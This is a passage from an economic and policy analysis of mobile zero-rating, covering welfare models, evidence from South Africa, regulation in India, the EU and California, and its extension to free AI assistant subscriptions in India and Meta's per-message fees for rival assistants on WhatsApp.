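All the models in this section so far have a single operator, at least in their basic form. *Bit-by-Bit Towards Unlimited* (Schnurr and Wiewiorra, 2018) also has one, and compares zero-rating, sponsored data and a ban when two content providers earn their revenue from advertising. A second operator might protect the weaker provider by giving it an alternative.

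In *Sponsored data with ISP competition*, Vyavahare, Manjunath and Nair find that competition between operators generally does not prevent sponsorship. The two operators end up with the same arrangement, and when one content provider earns much more per unit of data than the other, both operators get that provider to sponsor. Competition can even bring sponsorship about earlier, since each operator hopes free data will attract the other's customers.

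Under their own parameter values, data costs users 0.35 a unit and nobody can consume more than 4 units. If neither provider sponsors, people use 1.86 units of each service. If one sponsors, they use 3.29 units of it and 0.71 of the other, so the other provider loses 62 percent of its traffic. The average user's surplus rises from 0.80 to 1.74. Total welfare also rises, as long as the extra data costs little to carry.

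As in the single-network example, the operators take the sponsoring provider's whole gain. When the two providers earn similar amounts, both can lose by sponsoring. Vyavahare and colleagues warn that smaller providers may leave the market, in which case users' gains might not last.

### What decides the sign

| Model | Main assumptions | Who loses | Consumer surplus | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
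| Jeitschko and colleagues | One operator; identical users; unequal, partly substitutable services; no congestion | Provider the operator doesn't own, compared with separate firms | Zero by assumption | Up when both services, or the operator's own better one, are free |
| Somogyi | One operator; fixed capacity and subscription fee | People the congested network can't serve | Up if content is attractive; can fall if not | Up if content is attractive; down if not and providers earn similar amounts |
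| Gautier and Somogyi | One operator; fixed total use | Stronger provider and users | Down | Down |
| Jullien and Sand-Zantman | Websites don't compete; users can't see what a visit is worth | Sponsors, which the operator overcharges | Taken through the connection fee | Up if content is valuable enough |
| *Sponsored data with ISP competition* | Two operators; two equally attractive services | Usually the poorer provider, sometimes both | Up | Up in the example above |

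The most important difference between the models is whether free data leads people to use more of something they value. If it does, and the network has room, removing the data charge creates value that can outweigh a rival's loss. If total use is fixed or the network is full, zero-rating mostly changes who uses what, possibly for the worse. A double markup makes the gain larger, but only where users pay for both data and content. The gain also depends on extra use costing little, which is more plausible for data on an uncongested network than for AI inference.

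The gain is also larger when free data reaches people who would otherwise have no internet access. *Role of Digital Divide in Optimal Zero-Rating Policy* (Pandey, Bhalla and Bandyopadhyay, 2019) finds that zero-rating can then raise welfare in many cases, although the operator may not choose the best scheme. It favours correcting bad choices over a general ban. *Less than Zero* (Cho, Qiu and Bandyopadhyay, 2016) also finds that, under some conditions, the operator's preferred arrangement isn't the best one for society. For schemes without payments from providers, *Zero-Rating, Network Effects, and Capacity Investments* (Hoernig and Monteiro, 2018) finds that both users and society gain under a condition on network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it.

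Users do not necessarily share in a gain. In Jeitschko and colleagues' model, the operator takes all of it because users are identical and have no other operator. When users differ, a single connection fee can't capture everyone's surplus, and Jeitschko and colleagues say their welfare results might then need qualifying.

Like the Bayat model, most of these models are static, with a fixed set of firms and products. Gautier and Somogyi, however, consider investment by the operator and find that zero-rating gives it the right incentive to expand its network. Jeitschko and colleagues acknowledge that welfare could fall if lower profits drove providers out or discouraged new ones. They think new providers are more likely to start with low-quality services.

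Their model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In the table's example, if the weaker provider closed after the operator bought its rival, total welfare would fall from 1.646 to 1.5, still above the 1.385 under a ban. But if the weaker provider survived under a ban and eventually matched its rival's quality, total welfare would reach 2.03.

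## What happened where zero-rating was allowed and where it was banned

Economic models differ on who gains from zero-rating, and evidence from real networks only partly resolves the question. People seem to use a service more when its data is free. The evidence on data prices is weaker, and no study appears to have directly measured what startups or other small providers lost.

### Free WhatsApp and Twitter in South Africa

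The most detailed usage figures come from South Africa. Chen, Feamster and Calandro (2017) studied phone use from 2013 to 2015 in *Exploring the walled garden theory*, which they call exploratory. Their data came from My Speed Test, an app that people installed to test their mobile connection and that also recorded how much mobile and Wi-Fi data their other apps used. Several hundred of its users were in South Africa, where most people pay for data as they go.

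*How Does Zero-Rating Affect Mobile Data Usage?*, a Princeton CITP blog post by Feamster, gives preliminary results for two mobile operators. Cell C zero-rated WhatsApp from 19 November 2014 to 31 August 2015, and the average user's monthly WhatsApp traffic on its mobile network rose from about 7 megabytes to about 22. MTN zero-rated Twitter from May to July 2014, when the average Twitter user on its network exchanged as much as 40 megabytes a day, compared with about 10 at other times.

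If free data caused all of the growth in WhatsApp traffic, the usage factor c in the Bayat model would be about 0.32 (7 divided by 22), a stronger response than the 0.5 in the benchmark case. But WhatsApp use also grew more than sevenfold on Wi-Fi, to about 17 megabytes a month, even though zero-rating did not change the price there. Feamster also told a reader that apps zero-rated on one network gained use on networks that still charged for them.

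Zero-rating could have caused this wider growth too. Someone who gets used to WhatsApp on free data will probably open it at home as well, and friends on other networks will answer. Or WhatsApp may have been growing everywhere regardless. If use on the other networks doubled over the same months, Cell C's users might have reached 14 megabytes without any free data, and the free data would account for only 8 of the 15 extra megabytes. The post gives no figure for growth on the other networks, so a reader can't make this correction.

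The Twitter comparison is even weaker, because it is between a peak and a typical day, and the largest spike of 2014 came in the holiday season. According to the post, MTN began a second free period on 1 August 2014, the day after the first ended. If so, Twitter was still free during some of the comparison months.

Both apps were already popular, so the figures are weak evidence about startups. They also do not measure α, the share of users in the Bayat model who follow the free offer. Estimating α would require usage data for competing messaging apps on Cell C, which the post does not report.

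Cell C's offer was free at first, but from September 2015 its customers paid 5 rand, about 30 US cents, for up to a gigabyte of WhatsApp data over 30 days.

### Did free services bring people online?

The main defence of zero-rating is that it gives some access to people who cannot afford the internet. *Beyond Neutrality* (Ard, 2016) puts their number at over four billion. The best-known scheme for them was Facebook's Free Basics, which offered Facebook, Wikipedia and local services such as health advice and job listings without data charges. It grew to more than 60 countries within two years, according to *Inside the Walled Garden* (Sen, Ahmad and colleagues, 2017).

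Ard thinks it hard to dispute that a few free services are better than no access at all, but he is less sure of the long-term effect. Free services might reduce demand for affordable access to the whole internet, or they might show people why they would want it. He therefore recommends that regulators experiment and collect data. *Beyond ‘zero sum’*, a comparison of Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and South Africa, similarly argues that zero-rating could be acceptable as a short-term measure in some circumstances.

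Survey evidence suggests that few people first went online through a zero-rated service. The Alliance for Affordable Internet surveyed 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries, as described in *Is zero rating really bringing people online* (A4AI, 2016). Only 10 percent had ever used a zero-rated service, and 4 percent used one as their main connection. About 88 percent of those who had tried one had already been online. That leaves roughly 100 people, a little over 1 percent of the sample, whose first contact with the internet could have been a zero-rated service.

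Other users can still benefit. A person who runs out of credit can still send messages on a zero-rated app, which the survey's count of first-time users misses. But when A4AI asked what kind of free data people would prefer, 82 percent chose data that they could use on any website, with a time limit or a cap.

The low take-up is also a reason to doubt that zero-rating did much harm. If nine in ten users had never tried a zero-rated service, such services can't have taken many customers from small rivals in those eight countries, at least by the time of the survey.

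South Africa now requires some zero-rating by law. *Deadline looms for mobile network operators’ zero-rating obligations* (Davison, 2026) reports that MTN, Vodacom and Cell C have until 15 January 2027 to make the online content of public benefit organisations free of data charges. These organisations could seldom afford to sponsor data, so the exemption here favours organisations with low incomes, because the state chose which ones benefit.

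### What happened to data prices

An operator that zero-rates its own video service has a reason to limit ordinary data, because customers value free video more when they expect to run out. European regulators found in 2015 that consumers valued zero-rated video under a 10-gigabyte cap, but that zero-rating hardly affected their choices under a 50-gigabyte cap.

Prices in 2014 fit this account. Alimonti's *Zero-rating and universal access* cites a Digital Fuel Monitor report on 41 EU and OECD countries, 32 of which had zero-rating. Mobile data plans in those 32 countries became significantly more expensive during the year, especially at operators that zero-rated video from a partner or from their own corporate group. One such operator tripled the price of its 4G plans. In the other countries, operators tended to raise caps without raising prices. The Dutch operator KPN doubled its caps, which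 halved its average price per gigabyte.

These are correlations over one year, and weak competition could explain them, since an operator with few rivals can more easily raise prices and favour its own video. The report also came out years before the EU's highest court ruled against zero-rating, so it can't show whether data became cheaper after the rulings.

### Why startups' losses are missing from the evidence

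Revenue data is confidential, and usage data can't replace it. In data from several hundred phones, a service that one person in a hundred uses would appear only a handful of times, and a company that never launched because customers could use its rivals without paying for data would not appear at all.

The digital-rights group EFF cites a study by CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, as confirmation that operators can drive users towards zero-rated products. Together with the models, this evidence makes losses plausible for small providers outside a scheme. The size of these losses is unknown, though they were probably small in the A4AI countries. Step 1 of the argument about AI, that zero-rating hurts low-income content providers, therefore rests mostly on theory.

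### Open and exclusive schemes

The harm also depends on which services can join. An exclusive scheme covers services the operator picks, such as its own app, a partner's app or the app of a company that pays to be included. An open scheme admits any provider in a category, such as music or video, that meets published terms, usually without a fee. Maria Paz Canales, in a briefing paper published alongside Alimonti's, argues that open schemes are less likely to do harm, and that the risk falls further as more services take part. She is more worried about schemes that favour an operator's own services or that providers pay for, particularly when the companies involved dominate their markets.

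The Bayat model supports the distinction. An open scheme without a fee works like sponsorship at a price of zero, and in the model's single-network example the low earner gains most at that price.

But a provider still has to meet the terms, and the operator has to recognise its traffic to exempt it. T-Mobile's Binge On required video streams that T-Mobile could identify. The scheme began in November 2015, but YouTube did not join until March 2016, after the two companies had worked out how to handle its streams. YouTube had the engineers and bargaining power to do that, while a small service might not get a reply from the operator.

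The cost of joining is also mostly fixed, so it weighs more on a small provider. If the technical work costs $8,000, a service with 400,000 viewers on that network spends 2 cents per viewer, and one with 800 viewers spends $10. Each additional operator may have its own terms and require the work again. A startup that decides joining isn't worth the trouble ends up in the same position as the low earner that can't afford sponsorship.

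Providers also cannot easily check whether an operator treats them correctly, because operators keep their methods secret. *Zero-Rating, One Big Mess* (Gegenhuber, Mayer and Weippl, 2024) reports more than 300 controlled experiments on how seven operators in the EU zero-rated four popular apps, and it found potentially problematic behaviour at almost all of the operators. A new kind of service faces a further difficulty because it may not fit any of an operator's existing categories.

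Alimonti accepts that a startup could in theory use zero-rating to win customers, but thinks established companies usually have more bargaining power in such deals. Small operators do sometimes gain from it. RIA's *Much ado about nothing* (2016) describes zero-rating in South Africa as a late entrant's strategy for winning market share.

### India's ban

In February 2016 the Indian telecoms regulator, TRAI, banned operators from charging different prices for data based on its content, with an exception for emergency services. Facebook had lobbied hard for Free Basics and said that more than 11 million people had written to the regulator in support, though TRAI confirmed only 1.89 million emails, as Ard recounts. Facebook withdrew the service from India within days of the ruling.

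TRAI reasoned that an operator controls only one edge of the internet and depends on many other networks to deliver what its customers request. If operators at every level could set prices by content, the openness on which the internet had grown would suffer. On this argument, an operator profits from its own deal while the harm falls on others, because a content provider that has to strike a deal with every network can no longer reach everyone by connecting once.

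TRAI also objected that small content providers would be unable to join such schemes and so would face a barrier to entry. Because most Indians were not yet online, it worried that operators would shape how newcomers understood the internet. TRAI was predicting these harms and had no measurements of them.

The ban covered even open schemes, but operators could still give away data that people could use on any site or service. It also applies only to the price of data, so on its face it does not cover the AI subscriptions that Indian operators now give away.

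### The European judgments

Since 2016, EU law has required internet access providers to treat all traffic equally, but for several years national regulators generally judged zero-rating case by case. The EU's Court of Justice first ruled on zero-rating in September 2020, in a case about Telenor's Hungarian subsidiary. The company sold packages in which selected messaging or music apps didn't count against the customer's data allowance and kept working normally after it ran out, while everything else slowed down or stopped.

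The court's reasoning resembled the economists'. It held that such packages were likely to increase use of the favoured apps and reduce use of others, and that the effect would grow with the number of customers. It did not require proof that any particular company had lost business.

In September 2021 the court went further in three German cases about Deutsche Telekom's StreamOn and Vodafone's Vodafone Pass. It held that exempting partners' apps from the data allowance treats traffic differently for commercial reasons, which alone breaks the rule of equal treatment. It made no difference that any music or video provider could join StreamOn for free. The ruling left little use for the case-by-case economic assessment that Kraemer and Peitz (2018) had carried out.

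In April 2022, Germany's regulator ordered both companies to stop selling the options by July and to end them for existing customers by the end of March 2023. Operators could still offer free data that didn't depend on the app, such as unlimited use at weekends.

### The United States and California

The 2015 federal rules let the FCC act against zero-rating schemes that unreasonably disadvantaged users or content providers, but did not ban zero-rating outright. The FCC examined AT&T's charges under this standard. It repealed the rules under the first Trump administration and voted in April 2024 to restore them, but a federal appeals court suspended the new version that August.

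The Sixth Circuit struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules on 2 January 2025. It held that broadband is an "information service" under the Communications Act, so the FCC has no power to impose such rules on it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025). Courts had deferred to the agency's reading of the law until the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. The Sixth Circuit ruled on the agency's authority and did not decide whether zero-rating does harm. State laws remained in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*.

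California's law, passed in 2018, is the most important of these. California Assembly's *SB 822* prohibits operators from zero-rating only some of the services in a category, and from zero-rating in return for payment from a third party. Operators may zero-rate data regardless of which app uses it, provided that nobody else pays them to do so. The same prohibitions apply to mobile providers, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

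EFF's case for the law was that operators set data caps and then charge fees for exceeding them in order to push people towards the products they have exempted. The rule about whole categories answers this worry while leaving room for a scheme in which every video service takes part. The three legal regimes differ mainly in how they treat such a scheme:

| Scheme | India | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
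| Operator exempts its own app | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Content provider pays for the exemption | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Whole category exempt, no fee to join | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Free data for any use | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if no third party pays |

AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data caps as soon as California could enforce the law, according to *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* (van Schewick, 2026). There seems to be no published study of whether competing video services gained viewers once the exemption ended.

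A federal grant has put the law's future in doubt. In August 2026 the US government awarded California $1.42 billion to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Condition 50 of the grant bars the state from enforcing its net neutrality rules, among others, against any provider that receives the money. The condition lasts 14 years and covers those providers' services throughout the state, including their mobile networks. The NTIA, the federal agency in charge, argues that such rules threaten network construction and providers' finances.

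California accepted its federal BEAD broadband money in November but disputed the net neutrality condition attached to it (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). The state's utilities commission wrote that accepting the award did not release it from its legal duties. The NTIA replied that the award's terms were the entire agreement (The Dispute Index 2026, *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition*). As of 5 November, the commission's letter had not changed the NTIA's position (Neenan 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

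AT&T and Verizon are both due to receive part of the grant. If Condition 50 holds, California could not stop either company from again zero-rating its own video apps.

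## Sponsored AI subscriptions: free assistants with Indian phone plans

India's 2016 rule stops operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content, but lets them give away subscriptions to any service. In mid-2025 they began giving away subscriptions to AI assistants. In a sponsored subscription, someone other than the user pays for an assistant's paid tier for a limited time, usually as a benefit of a phone plan.

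A bundled subscription saves the user the subscription fee, whereas zero-rating saves only the data charge. Suppose two assistants each cost ₹400 a month and use ₹10 of data. If the operator zero-rates one, the user pays ₹400 for it and ₹410 for the other. If the operator instead gives the user a free subscription to one, the user pays ₹10 for it and ₹410 for the other. Neither offer changes the rival's price, but the free subscription makes the rival look much more expensive by comparison, since the gap is ₹400 rather than ₹10.

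A rival assistant with enough money can remove the disadvantage itself by cutting its subscription fee to zero, as OpenAI did in India without an operator's help, whereas a rival under zero-rating needs the operator's consent to make its data free. The operator can also widen the gap under zero-rating by raising data prices or lowering caps.

### The three offers

Airtel moved first, offering its customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, which normally cost ₹17,000, from July 2025. About 360 million people could claim it, and no other Indian operator had the same deal, according to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*. exchange4media's *Perplexity AI tops app store following Airtel deal, ousts ChatGPT* (2025) reported that Perplexity passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's Indian App Store within days. This is weak evidence of take-up, because most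 Indians don't use iPhones and a chart position doesn't show the number of users.

The offer ran into trouble within six months. Perplexity began asking Airtel customers for a payment card partway through the free year, and *From 'free for a year' to card-on-file* (Padmanabhan, 2026) describes the confusion and anger of people who thought they had a full year without conditions. Airtel closed the offer to new users in mid-January 2026. People who had already claimed it kept it for a year from activation, but India TV (2026) warned that subscriptions with billing details would turn into paid plans unless users cancelled. *Airtel Discontinues Free Perplexity Pro Offer Worth Rs 17,000* (Rahul M, 2026) reports that Airtel replaced the benefit with a year of Adobe Express Premium, a design tool.

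Google's offer with Jio was longer, giving 18 months of Google AI Pro from 30 October 2025. The plan includes greater use of Google's best Gemini model and 2 terabytes of cloud storage. It usually cost ₹1,950 a month in India, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Reliance Joins Free AI Race*, so 18 months came to the advertised value of ₹35,100.

At first, the free Gemini offer was limited to customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans costing at least ₹349, according to Voice&Data's *Reliance and Google partner to bring free Gemini AI Pro*. A year later, in October 2026, the Hindi newspaper Pratahkal reported that every adult on such a plan could claim it. Jio customers on these plans already had unlimited 5G data, so there was no data charge to waive for Gemini or its rivals.

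In mid-November 2026 Jio replaced the offer for prepaid customers with the design tool Canva Pro, according to *ജിയോ റീചാർജിൽ വൻ മാറ്റം* (2026), a report in the Malayalam daily Mathrubhumi. Existing users keep their 18 months only while they stay on an unlimited 5G plan of ₹349 or more, according to Chouhan (2026), in *Jio Discontinues Free Google AI Pro Subscription for New Users*. A customer who leaves Jio for Airtel could therefore also lose Google's assistant, which helps Jio keep customers.

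On 28 October 2025, two days before Google's offer, OpenAI announced that users in India could sign up for a free year of ChatGPT Go from 4 November, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported. Go was OpenAI's cheapest paid tier and had launched in India that August at ₹399 a month. The first free years ran out on 4 November 2026, according to Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026), and the plan renews at that price unless the user cancels.

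### Who bore the cost

OpenAI clearly paid for its own offer, but it is unclear who paid whom in the Jio deal. *Reliance and Google Partner to Accelerate India’s AI Revolution* (2025), published by Jio's parent Reliance Industries, discloses no payment in either direction. Outlook Business' *Reliance Ties Up with Google to Offer Gemini Pro Plan Free* says the offer comes "without any additional cost to Jio", which would mean that Google bore the cost, but "Jio" may be a mistake for "Jio's customers".

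The companies may not have paid each other for the subscriptions, because these were one part of a larger bargain. Reliance also agreed to help sell Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses, and to widen access in India to Google's AI chips. Google held 7.73 percent of Jio Platforms in June 2026, and Meta held 9.98 percent, according to The Week's *Jio Platforms IPO values firm above $130 billion* (2026). These stakes are far too small to make Jio's choice of assistant a case of an operator favouring its own content, as in Jeitschko and colleagues' model. Jio chose Google's assistant even though Meta has its own assistant and a larger stake.

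The expected return for Airtel was more data use and revenue per customer, according to Storyboard18's *Airtel’s bold bet*, while Perplexity gained a way to reach hundreds of millions of people.

In the Bayat model, a provider pays for data out of what each user brings in. A developer that gives away a subscription, by contrast, earns little or nothing from the user at first and pays for inference throughout. The free subscription is an investment, and how much the developer can afford depends more on its cash and its investors than on what it currently earns per user.

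Free subscriptions can be expensive for a young company. If serving one subscriber costs ₹100 a month (an invented figure) and 10 million people take a free year, the total is ₹12 billion, or about $135 million. In *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund puts Perplexity's annualised revenue at $500 million in April 2026, up 335 percent in a year. That implies about $115 million in April 2025, shortly before the Airtel deal.

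### Perplexity as the favoured startup

In the Airtel deal the startup, Perplexity, was inside the bundle, whereas in the four-step argument the startup is left out. In a report carried by Scroll.in, Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the digital policy publication MediaNama, said Perplexity lacked the name recognition of Gemini or ChatGPT and had nothing like Meta AI's place in WhatsApp. He said the deal would keep it competitive and help it "raise more money", and noted that its valuation had risen after the Indian offer began.

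Perplexity resembles the small provider in the earlier counterexample to Bayat and colleagues' concentration theorem, which gained from sponsorship because it had few existing users to pay for and many to win. It had no notable in-app revenue in India before the deal, so it gave up almost no sales there by going free. OpenAI had more to lose, since Indians spent $9 million on in-app purchases in ChatGPT in the second quarter of 2025, up 800 percent in a year, according to BusinessGhana.

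Still, Perplexity is an imperfect example of a startup model developer. Asplund describes it as "model-agnostic", meaning that its products can run on models from several companies, so it is closer to an application developer. The deal's exclusivity kept the offer from Airtel's competitors, but the reported terms did not bar Airtel from adding other startups' assistants. The deal shows that a small company can get into a bundle, but not that several could all get in.

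The advantage also did not last long. Less than four months later, Google partnered with the larger operator and offered 18 months free, compared with Perplexity's 12. Airtel dropped Perplexity's offer in January. According to Asplund, Perplexity has since given up on advertising and the mass consumer market to concentrate on an agent for professional work. Its revenue still grew quickly. It is hard to tell whether India helped, since the new users brought in little money at first but may have helped the company attract investors.

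### Who lost

ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity already had free tiers before July 2025, so any Indian startup with a consumer assistant already faced free competition. The free offers raised the quality of what people could get without paying. That hurts a startup most if it hoped to sell a better assistant than the free ones, and hardly at all if it couldn't have charged consumers anyway.

Losing a year's sales in India mattered little to the large companies. ChatGPT's $9 million of Indian in-app revenue was just over 1 percent of its $773 million worldwide in the same quarter. Both figures exclude subscriptions bought on the web. A developer with all its customers in India would risk its entire consumer income by matching the offer. This is close to the zero-rating result, in which the richer company can afford to be free and the poorer one can't, but here the advantage comes from income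 in other markets and has little to do with revenue per unit.

India does have developers in that position. Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, released a small model trained on Indian languages in 2024, and the government chose it the following year to build a larger national one. Bordoloi (2025), in *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft*, attributes the rush of free offers to India's failure to build a large language model of its own, which is an overstatement given Sarvam's work. But Bordoloi is right that no Indian assistant was competing on equal terms with ChatGPT or Gemini when the offers began.

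The free subscriptions probably aren't the part of these deals that matters most to Sarvam, which sells speech and language models to businesses and public bodies. Those customers don't choose a supplier because their staff have a free Gemini plan. Gemini Enterprise, which Reliance has promised to bring to Indian organisations, competes with Sarvam more directly. By contrast, Reliance's offer of Google's AI chips could make it easier for Indian companies to train models, if they are willing to depend on a competitor for compute.

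Startups may also lose data, since the offers encourage millions of people to talk to assistants from Google, OpenAI or Perplexity. For a company whose selling point is Indian languages, missing those conversations could matter more than losing a few subscriptions. How much more depends on how the large companies use the conversations in training and how much Indian-language data a startup can get elsewhere.

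### When the free period ends

The three offers come up for renewal at different times. The first Airtel customers' free years ended in July 2026. OpenAI has only about a month of renewal data, and no Jio customer has yet finished the 18-month offer.

| Offer | Free period | First free periods end | Usual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Pro with Airtel | 12 months | July 2026 | ₹17,000 a year |
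| ChatGPT Go from OpenAI | 12 months | 4 November 2026 | ₹399 a month |
| Google AI Pro with Jio | 18 months | End of April 2027 | ₹1,950 a month |

Early renewal figures could overstate how many people value the service, since some people pay because they forgot to cancel. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) includes instructions for stopping the charge. Renewals after three or four months would be better evidence.

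At the invented serving cost of ₹100 a month, a free year of ChatGPT Go costs OpenAI ₹1,200 per person. A user who then pays ₹399 a month brings in about ₹3,600 over the next year after serving costs, so OpenAI recovers its costs within that year if a third of users stay. For Google AI Pro, the free period costs ₹1,800 and a paying user brings in ₹22,200 a year after serving costs, so 8 percent would be enough. But Google's subscription costs more than five times as much as the ₹349 phone plan its users may have. Many of them would probably never have bought it, so the advertised ₹35,100 is a poor measure of what the free subscription was worth to them.

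Two things favour Google when the free plan ends. Anyone who has filled 2 terabytes with photos and files must pay for storage or move them. The free version of Gemini is also more limited than before. From 9 October 2026, users without a Google AI subscription can use only a single Flash-Lite model, a lighter version of Gemini, according to The News International's *Google to downgrading Gemini for free, AI Plus users* (2026). A Jio customer who declines to pay in 2027 would therefore lose more than one who had declined a year earlier.

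OpenAI charges ₹399 for ChatGPT Go, while many Jio customers still get Gemini's paid tier for free. It seems to expect some users to leave for that reason. *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that some users who try to cancel, giving price as the reason and Gemini as the alternative, are offered ₹99 a month for three months. OpenAI also extended advertising to India in 2026 for adults on its Free and Go tiers, so it can earn something even from users who stop paying (Prokerala, *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*).

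### Free trial, predatory pricing or zero-rating

ChatGPT Go's free year looks like an ordinary free trial, apart from its length. OpenAI gave away its own product for a stated period and then asked for the price it had charged before. Google's normal trial of AI Pro in India lasts one month, but Jio's customers got 18 months. One month is probably enough to find out whether an assistant is useful. The remaining months mostly build habits, which benefits the supplier even if its product isn't the best.

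Predatory pricing is a more serious charge. Under India's Competition Act, a dominant company may not sell below cost in order to reduce competition or eliminate competitors. A free assistant is below cost because every answer uses compute, but dominance is harder to establish. In 2017 the Competition Commission of India dismissed Airtel's complaint about Jio's free calls and data because Jio, as a newcomer to the mobile market, was not dominant. Perplexity would have the same defence today. Google and OpenAI could each cite competition from the other, although a complainant might cite Google's position in search or on Android phones.

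Predatory pricing is normally profitable only if the company can raise prices after its rivals have gone. ChatGPT Go still costs ₹399, though it now comes with ads, and Google has cut what it offers non-paying users. Those changes make the services worse value, but they don't look like the behaviour of a company with no competitors left, which wouldn't need to take three-quarters off the price to stop a customer from moving to Gemini.

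The bundles resemble zero-rating mainly because the operator can pick one partner and put its product in front of hundreds of millions of people. Scroll.in mentions Facebook's Free Basics in this context. But Free Basics gave people without data only a handful of services, whereas a Jio customer with free Gemini can open ChatGPT on the same unlimited connection. Those plans have no data charge that Jio could use to put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, so to make it harder to reach, Jio would have to block it, slow it or charge its developer for access.

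## Access fees for rivals only: Meta AI and other assistants on WhatsApp

Unlike Jio, Meta has restricted rival assistants. In October 2025 it announced that it would ban them from WhatsApp, and in March 2026 it let them back in Europe for a fee on every message. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app at no charge. Of all the AI bundles, this one is most like an operator zero-rating its own content while charging for the data used by a rival's.

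### Free access, then a ban, then a fee

The WhatsApp for Business API lets businesses such as shops and airlines connect their systems to WhatsApp and answer customers inside the app. An AI company can use the same interface to offer its assistant as a contact that people can message without installing anything else.

Meta opened the interface to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Luzia, an assistant from a Spanish startup, arrived on WhatsApp in April 2023, followed by Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025, according to the legal scholar Schrepel (2026, *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*). Meta's own assistant reached WhatsApp users in Brazil in October 2024.

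Rival assistants paid nothing for their answers because they only reply to people who have written first, and WhatsApp lets businesses reply free of charge for 24 hours after a customer writes to them. Businesses pay for marketing messages, order updates and log-in codes. *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner* (Gomes, 2026), written for the Brazilian competition authority CADE, quotes Meta's explanation of this pricing.

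On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to exclude any company whose main product on WhatsApp was a general-purpose AI assistant. A shop could still use AI to answer questions about its own goods. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to assistants already on the app. On 4 March 2026 Meta replaced the ban with a fee of between 4.90 and 13.23 euro cents per message, depending on the recipient's country.

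The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025. In April 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order free access, and Meta then offered a free month from 13 May while the two sides discussed a settlement. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms in force before 15 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). This interim measure, a temporary order that precedes any final ruling, lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest. The full decision appeared on 20 October 2026.

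In most of the EU, WhatsApp users went about seven weeks with no assistant except Meta's, and rivals faced the fee for another ten weeks. Ferrari and Crofts (2026) reported in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* that Poke, an assistant from the US startup Interaction, announced its return to WhatsApp in Europe two days after the order. It apparently hadn't come back during Meta's free month. A small company has little reason to rebuild a service around access that may end in a few weeks.

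### Italy and Brazil acted first

Before the ban, the Italian competition authority was already investigating Meta on a different theory. It suspected Meta of tying, which means supplying one product only together with another. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* describes the concern that, by placing Meta AI in WhatsApp, Meta steered its existing users into a new market without having to win them on merit. When Meta announced the ban, the authority widened its case, and in December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. Meta then exempted users with Italian phone numbers and later announced that it would charge rivals there about five euro cents a message.

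The Commission at first left Italy out of its own case because the Italian authority had already acted, according to SCL's *European Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures*. It added Italy in April.

The Commission's order makes the price of access the same for everyone, but free access does not change Meta AI's greater prominence in WhatsApp, which the Italian theory covers. Meta AI has a button in the app, and users can call it into a group chat by typing its name. To use a rival assistant, they first have to find its contact.

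In Brazil, the complaint came from the personal assistants Luzia and Zapia. They argued that Meta had spent almost two years inviting AI companies onto WhatsApp, launched a competing assistant there, and then banned those companies. CADE's investigators suspended the ban on 12 January 2026 and set a fine of 250,000 reais for each day that Meta disobeyed. A federal court put that order on hold but reversed itself on 3 March, and CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order the next day. Such orders are uncommon in Brazil. Gomes counted 80 cases in which someone requested one, and CADE granted 26.

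Meta let the assistants back in but charged for their messages as marketing. In April CADE ruled that this also broke the order, and kept the daily fine running until Meta complied in full. Meta had argued that the order prohibited exclusion, not charging, and that its fee was commercially reasonable. In response, CADE relied on the concept of a constructive refusal to deal, in which a dominant company formally offers access but on terms so costly that rivals are effectively excluded.

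The fine may be too small to stop Meta from charging rival assistants. It comes to roughly €40,000 a day, which Meta would collect from 800,000 messages at the Italian rate of five cents each. Brazil has about 148 million WhatsApp users, so a popular assistant could plausibly send more than 800,000 messages a day, if it could afford the fee. CADE has yet to rule on whether the original ban was illegal.

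### What a fee per message does to an assistant

Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" when she announced the order, but she gave no details, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026).

A hypothetical example shows why she could be right. Suppose one user in 20 pays €10 a month for an assistant and the rest use it free. Average revenue is then 50 cents per user per month, which covers Meta's fees for ten answers at the lowest rate and three at the highest. A user who asks ten questions a day would cost the company between €14.70 and €39.69 a month in fees, before inference costs.

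The same rates would matter little to a travel agent who earns €30 on a booking and sends five messages about it, since those five messages would cost between 25 and 66 cents in total. The effect of the fee depends on revenue per message, just as revenue per gigabyte matters in the zero-rating models. An assistant sends many messages and earns little on each, which makes it a low-income provider in the technical sense. That is probably true of ChatGPT too, however much money OpenAI has.

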